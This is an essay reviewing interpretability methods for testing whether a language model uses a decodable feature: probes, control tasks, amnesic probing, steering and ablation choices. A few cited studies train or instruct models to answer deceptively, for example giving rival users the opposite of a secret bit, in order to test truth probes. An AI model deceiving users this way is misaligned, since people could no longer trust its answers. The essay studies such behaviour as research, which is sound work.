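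Two states, $r$ and $r'$, may both carry the subject's number. If the model reads only $r$, removing $r$ changes the verb and removing $r'$ does not. If the model reads both and either is enough, the verb changes only when both are removed. The same is true if $r'$ is a backup that acts only when $r$ is missing. Removing $r$ alone would therefore make it look unused in the last two cases, although the model normally relies on it in all three. Removing both states reveals the mistake but can't distinguish a redundant copy from a backup. To do that, the researcher has to measure what $r'$ contributes while $r$ is intact.

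Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe an experiment on mice that used this strategy. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in a motor area on both sides of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, the activity was disrupted but soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, it had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Either side could maintain the plan for the movement and restore it in the other. An experimenter who had silenced only one side, and looked only at the end of the wait, might have concluded that the plan did not depend on that side.

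If an edit changes only the feature and the model's output changes, then the model depends on that feature, whether or not other routes could stand in for it. Such an effect is better evidence of use than a null result is of disuse, because a null result could also mean that another route stood in for the feature after the edit.

### Three claims of rising strength

Papers often say that a model "uses" a feature when their evidence supports something weaker. It helps to separate three claims.

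The weakest is that the state has an effect. Joshi and colleagues write such claims with Judea Pearl's do-operator, in which $do(h := h_1)$ means setting the state $h$ to the value $h_1$ and letting the rest of the computation run as usual. The effect is then a difference between two interventions:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\big[m(x) \mid do(h := h_1)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\big[m(x) \mid do(h := h_0)\big]$$

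Here $D$ is a set of prompts, $m$ is a downstream quantity, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the prompts. In the agreement example, $h$ is the part of the activation at "keys" that lies along the number direction, $h_0$ and $h_1$ are its typical values for plural and singular subjects, and $m$ is the logit difference between "are" and "is". If $\Delta$ is not zero, the state has an effect. It may still have one if $\Delta$ is zero, because opposite effects on different prompts can cancel in the average.

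Joshi and colleagues consider a researcher who makes a model refuse requests by editing its activations. The result supports only the claim that intervening at this point changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the edit will work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

A stronger claim is that a specific component reads information about X from the state. In pythia-1b, the obvious candidate is the layer-13 attention head that carries the subject's number towards the verb. A researcher could test this by giving only that head the singular version of the activation at "keys", leaving every other component with the plural version, and checking whether the head's output matches what it would be for a singular subject. A change in the verb after an ordinary edit would not be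 enough, since the information might have reached the verb through another component.

What a state represents also depends on what uses it. In the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory, as Landau and Keren present it, the function of a representation depends partly on the downstream subsystems that use it, not only on what caused it. They therefore think that working out what a language model represents requires analyzing which components interact, and how, when the model carries out a task.

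The strongest claim is that the model uses the state as a representation of X. To explain what this claim adds, *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) uses the philosopher William Ramsey's challenge that calling something a representation should explain more than calling it a reliable link in a causal chain. A bimetallic strip bends as the temperature changes, but calling it a representation of temperature explains little unless the system it belongs to uses it as a stand-in for temperature. For grammatical number, it would be good evidence of a stand-in if several consumers responded to the state as a plural subject requires, one by favouring "are" and another by favouring "they" over "it". If the state only raised the score of "are", we could describe it just as well as a link in the chain that leads to "are".

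Two of the five principles that Hu and colleagues propose for interpretability research draw similar distinctions. One separates represented information from information that the computation uses. They call information "represented" if someone can decode it from the state, so a state can represent number in their sense without satisfying premise 1, but this is only a difference in vocabulary.

The other principle separates causal relevance from causal role. Ablation, patching or steering can show that behaviour depends on a component without settling what the component does. Hu and colleagues give the example of a brain region in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing the region disrupts the bird's song immediately, but after permanent damage the song recovers. They infer that sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits downstream, so its effect does not isolate what the region itself contributes.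 They advise researchers to state which operation a component is supposed to perform, then predict where and when an intervention will have an effect, and which quantities will and will not change. For example, a component that carries the subject's number should affect whether the verb is "is" or "are", but have little effect on whether the model writes about keys being lost or found.

### Use for which task, on which inputs, by which consumer?

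All of these claims are relative to a task. In an example from Baker and colleagues, the texture of a maze's walls doesn't help a rat find the way through, but it matters if the rat is looking for a place to climb out. Similarly, the subject's grammatical number matters for choosing between "is" and "are" but not for "fell", which has the same form in the singular and the plural. A researcher who edits the activation at "keys" and measures only the probability of "fell" may find no effect. But the model may use the same activation a few words later to choose between "it" and "they", since attention heads at later positions can still read it. Baker and colleagues count such delayed effects as use, including effects on memory.

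The choice of inputs matters even when the task is fixed. Suppose the final gate in Geiger and colleagues' circuit computed whether both pairs match, rather than whether the shape gate and the face gate agree. Changing the value of the face gate would then change the output only when the shapes match. If the experimenter tested only inputs whose shapes differ, the face gate would appear to have no effect.

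Consumers can differ, since one attention head may read grammatical number from a state that another head ignores. Baker and colleagues compare information in a difficult format to an encrypted file, which arguably represents its original contents only for people who have the key and can use it.

A model can also use a state internally without changing the text it writes. Suppose an edit lowered pythia-1b's average logit difference from 3.48 to 1. The correct verb would still typically be about 2.7 times as probable as the wrong one, so a model that always picks the more probable word would write the same sentence. Measuring the logits would reveal this effect, but it could miss a head that reads the subject's number and writes something that later layers cancel or ignore on that prompt. In that case the claim about the consumer is true, although the state has no effect on the output through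 that head. The three claims therefore form a ladder only if $m$ can be any downstream quantity, including what a single component writes.

### Harding's criteria

Harding gives the most detailed account of how one might test such claims with probes. She asks when a pattern of activations represents a property. A pattern is the set of activations that the model produces at one place across all the inputs of a task. A single activation is not enough because, like a single message, it is informative only relative to some way of decoding it. She proposes three criteria. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property.

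She tests for information by training a probe and checking that it still works on inputs it did not see in training. The test for use is harder to define, because nobody knows how the later layers decode a property such as number. Harding lets probes stand in for them. Let $G$ be the set of accurate probes that are plausible substitutes for the later layers, for example because they are linear and no bigger than they need to be. An edit $a$ removes information about number from the activation $h$ only if it makes every one of these probes less certain:

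$$H\big(g(a(h))\big) > H\big(g(h)\big) \quad \text{for every } g \in G$$

If a probe gives "plural" a probability of 99%, the entropy of its answer is about 0.08 bits. An edit that lowers the probability to 50% raises the entropy to one bit. Harding requires this increase in every plausible probe to avoid false negatives. If an edit raises the entropy of only one probe, later layers may still be able to read grammatical number in some other way, and the experiment will then find no effect even though the model uses the information.

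The edit must also leave everything else alone. For every other property $Y$, and every plausible probe $g_Y$ for it,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(g_Y(h)\,\|\,g_Y(a(h))\big) \approx 0$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. This condition is meant to prevent false positives like the one in the "waves" example, where the edit also scrambles the sentence structure.

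The model counts as using the information if an edit that meets both conditions makes its output worse "in an expected way". Harding credits an anonymous referee with an example that shows why this qualification is needed. After "the man with the children", a model gives "is" 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about number leaves the two verbs at 50% each, the model was using it. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the edit has changed the tense and left agreement intact. A researcher who measured only the probability of "is" would wrongly see stronger evidence of use in the second case, where it falls to zero, than in the first, where it falls to 50%.

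Her test for misrepresentation is to correct a state that is wrong about the property and see whether the output improves.

No experiment can fully meet Harding's conditions, because nobody can train a probe for every other property, and Harding considers it an open question which probes belong in $G$. She offers the conditions as an ideal that experiments can approach. Researchers can train several probes for each property, control for the properties that appear in plausible rival explanations, and compare the edit with random edits of the same size. Part of premise 3 could still be false, because an edit might satisfy all the probes and yet produce an activation that the model would never produce itself. Harding suggests choosing the smallest edit that works, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

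### When the feature is truth

It is clear what a model should do differently when the grammatical number of a subject changes. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) consider a feature for which this is much less clear, namely whether the model takes a sentence to be true. They set four requirements for a state to count as belief-like, all matters of degree. What researchers decode from the state should mostly be true on questions where the model ought to know the answer (accuracy). It should be consistent across rephrasings and logical combinations of sentences (coherence). The same decoding method should work across subjects (uniformity). And the model should tend to rely on the state, in the role appropriate to belief, to determine its output (use).

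They include use partly because the other requirements are too easy to satisfy by accident. In earlier work, they examined probes that identified true statements with an accuracy of over 80%. The statements included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negated ones such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had been detecting something other than truth. More varied sentences would help, but a property such as "true and easy to verify online" would still coincide with truth on almost any list of settled facts.

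In their example of a test for use, a model must advise someone going out in the rain who can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. It recommends the umbrella. The experimenter then moves the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, because it offers at least some protection, that is evidence of use. The new advice is worse, but we would expect it from a model that had lost only this belief. A recommendation of the apple would be harder to explain this way.

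Such predictions depend on what the rest of the model does with its beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help both a model that tries to tell the truth and one that tries to deceive, though the two will write very different things. Premise 2 requires a change in the state to have the effect that a change in X would have. Grammar determines that effect for grammatical number, but for belief the researcher needs a hypothesis about the rest of the computation before the experiment can be evidence for or against use.

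### Can a text predictor use anything?

Premise 1 assumes that it makes sense to speak of a language model using information. One might object that developers train it only to predict text, so it has no goals for its states to serve. Herrmann and Levinstein find a version of this objection in Murray Shanahan's work, which argues that a bare language model has no real knowledge because it only predicts sequences.

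They reply that this confuses a system's goal with how the system achieves it. Natural selection favours organisms that leave descendants, and it has produced animals that track the truth about some things because doing so helped them survive and reproduce. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, add that a model trying to predict the words of a physics textbook would benefit from some internal grasp of physics. Grammatical number is a simpler case, since a model cannot reliably predict "are" after "The keys near the cabinet" without somehow tracking the subject's number.

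Contrary to the objection, the functional criterion also doesn't require a model that wants anything. It requires only a consumer and some standard by which the result can be better or worse. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training provides this standard because it keeps the weights that reduce prediction error, much as natural selection keeps traits that increase fitness. They think it doesn't matter that mutations are random and training adjustments are not, because selection and training both establish what counts as normal and abnormal functioning.

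Theories that tie function to history have an odd consequence in the case of Swampman, an exact copy of a living person that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. The copy has no evolutionary past, so on the classical versions of these theories its states represent nothing. Landau and Keren report that Shea allows Swampman's states, which have no settled content at first, to acquire it once he begins to learn from success and failure. On that view, a trained network's states can also have content, even though the network did not evolve. But interventions can't reveal a network's history, because one whose weights arose by pure chance would respond to every ablation and patch exactly as a trained network with the same weights does. Anyone who thinks that function depends on history therefore also needs the record of how developers trained the model.

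That record may not point to a single function. Developers first train a model to predict text and then adjust it with other objectives, and it can pick up new tasks from examples in a prompt. Harding avoids the problem by letting the researcher specify the task and a measure of success on it. This makes the experiments well defined but limits what they show. An experiment might show that a model uses a state to predict what a lying character in a novel will say next, but it would take another experiment to show whether the model uses the same state when it answers a user's question.

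## Information that can be read out but is not used

A network whose activation has only two coordinates is enough to separate decoding from use. Let $s$ be the grammatical number of the subject, with $s = 1$ for plural and $s = -1$ for singular. The network writes $s$ to both coordinates, $a$ and $c$, but computes the verb from the first alone:

$$a = s, \qquad c = s, \qquad \text{logit}(\text{are}) - \text{logit}(\text{is}) = 2a$$

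A probe that reads $c$ classifies every sentence correctly, but setting $c$ to zero does not change the network's output. Setting $a$ to zero makes the network give the two verbs equal probability.

Suppose a researcher trains the probe on both coordinates instead. Neither fits the data better, so an ordinary probe, which penalises large weights, will give them equal weight and point along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. Ablating that direction sets both coordinates to zero, and the preference for the right verb disappears. The researcher could correctly say that the network depends on something along the probe's direction, but half of the probe's weight lies on a coordinate that nothing downstream uses.

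### From control tasks to amnesic probing

Interpretability researchers worked out most of this between 2019 and 2022, on models that are small and old by current standards. They first worried that a probe might learn the task itself. A large probe can learn which words are plural from any activation that preserves the word's identity. Its accuracy then reflects its own training more than how the model organises information.

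Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They trained probes to name each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained the probes again. ELMo cannot have organised its activations around these random labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. The gap between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

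$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real grammatical labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference (called selectivity) of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones. Because this second probe learned random labels almost as well as real ones, its high accuracy on the real labels was weak evidence about what ELMo encodes.

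Control tasks are still standard. Barez and colleagues give them as the baseline for probes, and researchers adapt the random labels to the shortcut they want to rule out. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. One of the controls therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for parity (whether a count is odd or even) are right at least 99.97% of the time, while control probes stay within 0.2 percentage points of 50%.

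None of this would show that the toy network does not use the coordinate $c$. A probe on $c$ would do perfectly on the real labels and badly on random ones, because $c$ contains only the subject's number.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether models encode properties that do not help with their task. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgement. A probe of the model trained on this data could still tell past from present in other sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on the same number of sentences of mixed tense.

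Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When the models started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63%, which was still above the 50% expected by chance and about the same whether or not tense was useful for the task. The experiment therefore showed that models retain and even acquire information they don't need, but it could not identify which of their information is necessary.

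In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it and measuring the damage to the model's word predictions. They trained a linear probe for the property and set the component of every activation along the probe's direction to zero. A new probe trained on the edited activations may still find the property along another direction, so they removed that direction too, and repeated this until a new probe did at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common value. (For a property with many values, each round removes several directions.) They then passed the edited activations to the part of BERT that predicts words. Because any large deletion may do harm, they also removed the same number of random directions as a control.

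BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and before any deletion it predicted about 94% of the words correctly. For four of the six properties, the results were:

| Property removed | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before removal (most common value) | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
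| Part of speech | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Whether a phrase starts here | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The part-of-speech result is good evidence that the model uses this information, since removing it did far more harm than randomly deleting the same number of dimensions. The figure for grammatical relations is less informative than it looks, because deleting any 738 of the 768 dimensions ruins the model.

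When BERT can see the words it is predicting, phrase starts behave like the unread coordinate. A probe finds them easily, and BERT predicts words just as well without them. Elazar and colleagues also tested BERT with those words hidden, as in its training. Removing phrase starts then lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and removing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random deletions. BERT therefore seems to make a little use of phrase boundaries at this stage. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used them.

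In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) applied the same procedure to agreement. They gave BERT sentences with the verb hidden and deleted number information at either the subject or the hidden verb. BERT encoded number differently at nouns and verbs. Deleting the directions that carry number at nouns had no effect at the verb, and deleting the directions from verbs had no effect at the noun. A researcher who trained a probe on verbs and ablated its directions at the subject would wrongly conclude that the model ignores the subject's number.

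They also found that BERT, an ordinary trained model, keeps information at the noun after it stops using it to choose the verb. Probes could read the subject's number from the noun almost perfectly in all twelve layers, but deleting it there damaged verb agreement only up to layer 8. By the later layers, BERT had already copied the information elsewhere and no longer used the copy at the noun for this choice.

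### A probe's weights do not show what the model reads

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) later studied which part of a probe's direction the model uses, in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They gave Gemma-2-9B factual statements to label "True" or "False", with an instruction to answer deceptively. They used an existing truth probe at layer 20 with an AUROC of 0.98, which means that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one 98% of the time.

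They then split the activations into the 16,384 units of a sparse autoencoder and ranked the units in two ways. One ranking used $|w \cdot d_i|$, where $w$ is the probe's weight vector and $d_i$ the vector that unit $i$ writes. The other measured how much a small change in the unit's strength would change the logit difference between "True" and "False". The top 200 units of the two rankings had only 22 in common. Finally, they ablated sets of 16 units and counted how often the answer flipped:

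| What they ablated | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 units that contribute most to the probe's reading, given how active they are | 17.6% |
| 16 units high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 units whose vectors align best with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 units with the largest estimated effect on the answer | 5.4% |
| 16 random units | 0.8% |

The paper's title overstates these results, because the probe's direction does affect the answer. However, the probe's weights don't reliably identify the units that matter. A unit can align closely with the probe but rarely be active, and ablating such a unit usually changes nothing. Ablating the best-aligned units flipped half as many answers as ablating the units high in both rankings, even though it removed more of the activation (13.9% of its length against 5.7%) and shifted the probe's reading more.

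The flips also went mostly in one direction. In a run on 800 statements, ablating the units high in both rankings changed 86 of 710 "True" answers to "False" and only 4 of 90 "False" answers to "True". Tiwari and colleagues take the consistent direction as a sign of causal control. It is a sign of that, but the units might carry a general bias towards "True" as well as information about each statement.

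Neuroscientists face a similar difficulty with encoding models, which predict a brain area's activity from the features of an image. In *Representation with a capital 'R'*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle fitted two of them to one person's fusiform face area. Both models predicted the area's average response from the same 4,096 units of AlexNet, an image classifier, and differed only in how the regression chose its weights. One spread weight over many units, while the other allowed no negative weights and set most to zero. The two models predicted responses to new images about equally well.

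Prince and colleagues then took the 41 units (1%) with the largest weights in each model, set them to zero in AlexNet and measured how much worse it became at recognising each of 1,000 categories. The two patterns of damage correlated at only 0.149. The sparse model's units mattered most for categories such as trombones and balance beams, whose photographs often include faces. The other model's units mattered for container ships and poles. Two models can therefore fit the same recordings and make quite different predictions about what a lesion would impair. Because the lesions were made in AlexNet rather than in a brain, they don't show which model is right about the face area.

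### When steering does nothing

Researchers can also test a readable feature by steering along its direction. In several recent experiments, this had little effect, which the researchers often describe as a gap between what a model encodes and what it uses. The strength of the evidence from a null result depends on the experiment.

In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied the realization effect, the tendency of human gamblers to take more risk after a loss on paper, which they might still recover, than after a settled one. They took 756 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair describing an outcome as open and the other as settled, and computed the average difference between the two prompts' activations at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B. The resulting direction distinguished the settled prompt from the open one in 91% of new pairs, and in 81% of pairs that also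 asked the model to place a bet or choose an investment risk.

Across all prompts, bets were about 84 Swiss francs larger for each standard deviation increase in the "settled" reading. Accounting for other differences between the prompts reduced this apparent effect to 5 francs, which was indistinguishable from zero. Within matched pairs, the change in the reading had a correlation of 0.072 with the change in the bet and 0.001 with the change in stated risk preference. Steering also gave little evidence of use. At every strength the median change was zero, and pushes in opposite directions both raised the average bet slightly.

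This is reasonable evidence that the model does not use this direction at this point to set its bets, but weaker evidence that it does not use information about whether a loss is settled. Walsh and Barkett steered only one layer, and only at the final token. When they also steered the model while asking it directly whether an outcome was settled, the share of "settled" answers rose only from 14% to 20%, and accuracy stayed close to chance. An intervention that barely changes the answer to a direct question might miss an effect on bets even if there is one.

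*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a model that must have used a piece of information, although steering suggested otherwise. In each conversation, the prompt states a secret bit and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite, until it gave rivals the wrong bit every time, which it could not have done without using the true bit. A probe trained on conversations with both kinds of user then read the true bit perfectly in new conversations with rivals. Yet steering along the probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, with pushes up to 1.35 times the typical length of an activation.

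The model must have used the right bit, because it could not otherwise have given the wrong one every time. Either it took the bit from other states or directions, or the push was too weak to change the answer. The strength of the push may well matter. In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, trained in the same way, a push of 2.18 times the typical length made 57% of answers to rivals truthful when the bit was 1. As Jayabahu points out, this result is ambiguous. The push was the same in every conversation, so it might have favoured the answer "1" without affecting how the model uses the true bit.

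The toy network shows how dose can mislead. Take a plural subject and push its activation a distance $\alpha$ against the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. Coordinate $a$ falls from 1 to $1 - \alpha/\sqrt{2}$, so the logit difference becomes

$$2\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = 2 - \sqrt{2}\,\alpha$$

The network gives "are" the higher logit until $\alpha$ reaches $\sqrt{2}$, the length of the whole activation. The logit difference falls from the start, but a researcher who used smaller pushes and recorded only which verb scored higher would report no effect.

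*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) examines the errors Llama-3.1-8B makes on multiple-choice medical questions that it usually gets right. A probe separated these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy, slightly better than the 66.7% that always guessing the more common kind would have scored. Liu then tried 29 ways of steering the model towards correct answers, but none reliably raised its score on 1,273 test questions.

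In the runs that Liu examined in full, steering changed between 38% and 56% of the answers but did not improve them overall. Removing the error direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, whereas removing random directions made almost no difference. A small network that Liu trained to edit the same activations non-linearly raised accuracy by 2.8 points. Liu suggests that the direction overlaps with ones the model needs for the task, or that the model needs this direction itself to reason correctly. On either account, the failure of steering to correct the errors does not show that the model does not use the direction.

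The timing of the signal is another reason not to expect a correction. Liu's probe read the last token of a finished answer. A similar probe at the end of the question, before the model had begun its answer, was right only 54.4% of the time, against 50% by chance. Much of the signal that Liu's probe detected therefore arose while the model was answering, and it may partly record a mistake the model had already made.

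A null result from steering would be stronger evidence that a model does not use a feature if the same intervention, at the same place and strength, changed a behaviour that it should change. Liu ran this check with refusal, and the intervention worked. Varying the layer and strength, measuring logits as well as answers, and showing that steering changes the feature in the way ordinary text does would also help. Conversely, some directions steer a model even though no probe can read the feature from them.

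### Categories in the visual system

Brain scans contain the same surplus of readable information. Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, used scans of 15 people who had looked at 92 pictures of objects. At each point in the scan, they trained a classifier on the surrounding activity to tell animate objects from inanimate ones. The classifiers succeeded at 11,745 points, throughout the part of the visual system that recognises objects.

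To find out where this information might guide behaviour, Grootswagers and colleagues measured how far each picture's activity lay from the classifier's boundary. If the brain sorts objects by a similar boundary, people should sort pictures far from it faster than pictures close to it. The researchers compared the distances with the reaction times of other people who sorted the same pictures online. For animate objects, the distances predicted reaction times at 6,410 points. In a second experiment, with 118 pictures and whole-brain scans, the classifier succeeded at 8,824 points and the distances predicted reaction times at 2,015. Classifiers could tell faces and bodies apart at 10,661 points, but the distances predicted how fast people recognised a face as a face at only 226, and how fast they recognised a body as a body at none.

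The test is a good filter, but it cannot show that the brain uses the information. An area that only receives information spilling over from elsewhere would also pass, and the paper explicitly disclaims a causal link. A point that fails may still contribute, because scans are noisy and the reaction times came from other people. For inanimate objects, no point passed in either experiment, although people can sort them.

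### Is easily decoded information probably used?

Ritchie and colleagues call the inference from decoding to representation the decoder's dictum. Its defenders can reply that they use linear classifiers, which should find only information that a downstream neuron could also pick up, and that it would be odd if the brain did not use such accessible information.

Ritchie and colleagues give a good explanation of how a brain scan can contain information that the brain doesn't use. Each point in a scan mixes the activity of many neurons, so a classifier may pick up a pattern that no neuron could detect. Classifiers decode the direction of motion better from scans of the primary visual cortex than from scans of area MT, even though most MT neurons respond selectively to direction and fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex do. Ease of decoding would therefore favor the primary visual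 cortex, whereas the stimulation experiments found that the brain uses the information in MT.

This answer has less force for language models, where a probe receives the same numbers as the next layer. The reply then depends on how often models carry information that they don't use. Suppose that a probe would almost certainly find a property if the model used it, and would find it with probability $q$ if the model did not. For a researcher who starts out undecided, Bayes' rule gives

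$$P(\text{used} \mid \text{decodable}) = \frac{1}{1 + q}$$

Successful decoding raises the probability of use from 50% to only 53% if $q$ is 0.9, but to 91% if $q$ is 0.1. Experiments by Ravichander and colleagues suggest that $q$ is high for common properties such as tense and number, since probes found every such property they tested in models whose task did not require it.

$q$ should be lower when a model has little spare capacity, because keeping information it doesn't use leaves less room for information it does. Ravichander and colleagues varied the number of dimensions in their models' activations on a made-up task and found that smaller activations carried less irrelevant information, with no loss of accuracy on the task. Large language models have activations with thousands of dimensions, but they also have to represent far more information, so it's hard to say how much spare capacity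 they have.

Information is also more likely to be used if the model had to work it out than if it came with the input word. The word "keys" carries its own grammatical number, but a masked verb in BERT starts with no information about number. By the middle layers, a probe can read the verb's number almost perfectly, so the model must have brought it from elsewhere in the sentence. Training would be unlikely to produce this if nothing used the result. Lasri and colleagues confirmed that the model uses the information in this case, because deleting it at the verb in the late layers damaged agreement.

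Jayabahu made a similar comparison. When the prompt stated the secret bit, a probe could read it by layer 4. When the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, the probe was at chance up to layer 16 and perfect by layer 24. The second result is better evidence that the model uses the bit, though the bit could still be a by-product of some other calculation.

The inference is safest when the behaviour requires the information and the model could get it from only one place. If the toy network had written $s$ to $a$ alone, its correct verbs would show that it used $a$. In language models, the information is usually available in several places. Until the final layers, attention heads can copy the subject's number from "keys" or from any other word that has picked it up. Accuracy on agreement fell by only about 10 points when Lasri and colleagues stopped the hidden verb from attending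 directly to its subject, but by up to 40 when they stopped every word from attending to the subject.

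## Removing a feature: what ablation shows

To test whether a model uses a feature that a probe can detect, a researcher can remove the feature and measure how much the model's performance drops. Later layers still need a complete activation as input, so the researcher has to substitute another value for the feature's own. An ablation therefore always compares the feature's actual value with a replacement, and the choice of replacement determines what the experiment tests.

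### A feature that is never zero

Suppose that a feature at "keys" has the value $v = 4$ for plural subjects and $v = 2$ for singular ones, that half of all subjects are plural, and that the model computes

$$\text{logit}(\text{are}) - \text{logit}(\text{is}) = 2v - 6$$

The difference is $+2$ for a plural subject and $-2$ for a singular one, so the model gives the right verb a probability of 88%, counting only these two verbs.

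Zero ablation sets $v$ to 0, which makes the difference $-6$ in every sentence, three times as far towards "is" as it ever gets without ablation. Measured against that baseline, the feature seems to raise "are" by 8 in plural sentences and by 4 in singular ones, even though a singular subject should favour "is". This happens because the $-6$ in the formula offsets the feature's average value of 3, and zero ablation removes that average along with the information about number.

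Mean ablation sets $v$ to 3. The difference becomes 0 in every sentence, so the feature contributes $+2$ for plural subjects and $-2$ for singular ones. This is exactly what the information about grammatical number contributes. Zero ablation is also a valid test, but it tests whether the later computation relies on the feature having roughly its usual value.

Resample ablation uses the value from another sentence chosen at random. This value is wrong half the time, and the model then confidently writes the wrong verb. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes a fourth replacement, the constant that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to the original. The following table shows the results of all four methods in the example. The last column is the average divergence between the original and ablated predictions, in nats (units like bits, but based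 on natural logarithms).

| Ablation | Replacement for $v$ | Logit difference afterwards | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −6 | 2.64 |
| Resample | 4 or 2 at random | +2 or −2 at random | 0.76 |
| Mean | 3 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Optimal | 3 | 0 | 0.33 |

The mean depends on which sentences are averaged. If only a tenth of them have plural subjects, the mean is 2.2, and mean ablation gives a difference of $-1.6$. The model's output then hardly changes on singular sentences but switches to the wrong verb on plural ones, even though the model itself is the same. The optimal constant is about 2.29, slightly above the mean.

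### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. It can delete information the model needs, or it can insert false information, which they call spoofing. A resampled value may make the model treat a plural sentence as a singular one. A value of zero may make it process a sentence in a way it never did in training.

Li and Janson estimated how much of the damage from ablation comes from spoofing in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. They tested it on indirect object identification, a task with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". They ablated each attention head and each MLP in turn. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. The constant used in optimal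 ablation carries no more information about the prompt than zero does, so they attribute the other 89% of the damage under zero ablation to spoofing.

No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage than the best constant. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average damage cannot be lower than that of the least harmful constant in the mixture. However, the researcher has to fit the best constant separately for each component and task.

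Zero ablation can also make irrelevant components look important. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes an attempt to cut a model down to the components a task needs. With zero ablation, the experimenters had to keep more components to preserve performance. They suggest that zeroing an irrelevant component can push later, relevant components into states they do not normally enter.

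Projecting out a direction is zero ablation along one axis. If $u$ is the direction, with length one, and $m$ is the average of $u \cdot h$ over ordinary inputs, the corresponding mean ablation is

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h - m)\,u$$

The two agree only if $m$ is zero. Elazar and colleagues set the components to zero when they removed part-of-speech information from BERT, so some of the damage they measured may come from the missing averages.

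### Removing one unit of a sparse autoencoder

SAE units need a further precaution, because the dictionary reconstructs the activation imperfectly. The usual procedure is:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the activation $h$ at the SAE's layer.
2. Encode $h$ to get the strengths $z$ of the units, and decode them to get the reconstruction $\hat{h}$.
3. Compute the error $e = h - \hat{h}$.
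4. Set the strength $z_i$ of the chosen unit to zero and decode again.
5. Add $e$ back, put the result in place of $h$, and run the remaining layers.

Everything except the unit's own contribution cancels, so the new activation is $h - z_i d_i$. Without the last step, the edit would also delete $e$, which can be a much bigger change than removing one unit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured the error of published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on prompts for six tasks. The SAE for the first layer missed 6% of the variance, and the one for layer 22 missed 53%.

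Keeping the error $e$ also has a drawback, because any information it contains about the feature survives the ablation. The experiment then underestimates how much the model relies on the feature.

For most SAE units, zero is a more natural replacement than it was in the example, because they are inactive on most tokens. This is not true of a unit that is active on every prompt of a task. Removing a plural unit without adding a singular one may also produce an activation that the model would not normally have, even though zero is a normal value for the unit itself.

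### Matched controls, graded doses and unrelated tasks

As in the experiments on BERT, the effect of a chosen deletion should be compared with the effects of random ones. For SAE units, a fair control is a random unit, or a random set of the same size, that is active about as often and as strongly. Removing rarely active units usually changes nothing, so if they were the controls, almost any frequently active unit would look important.

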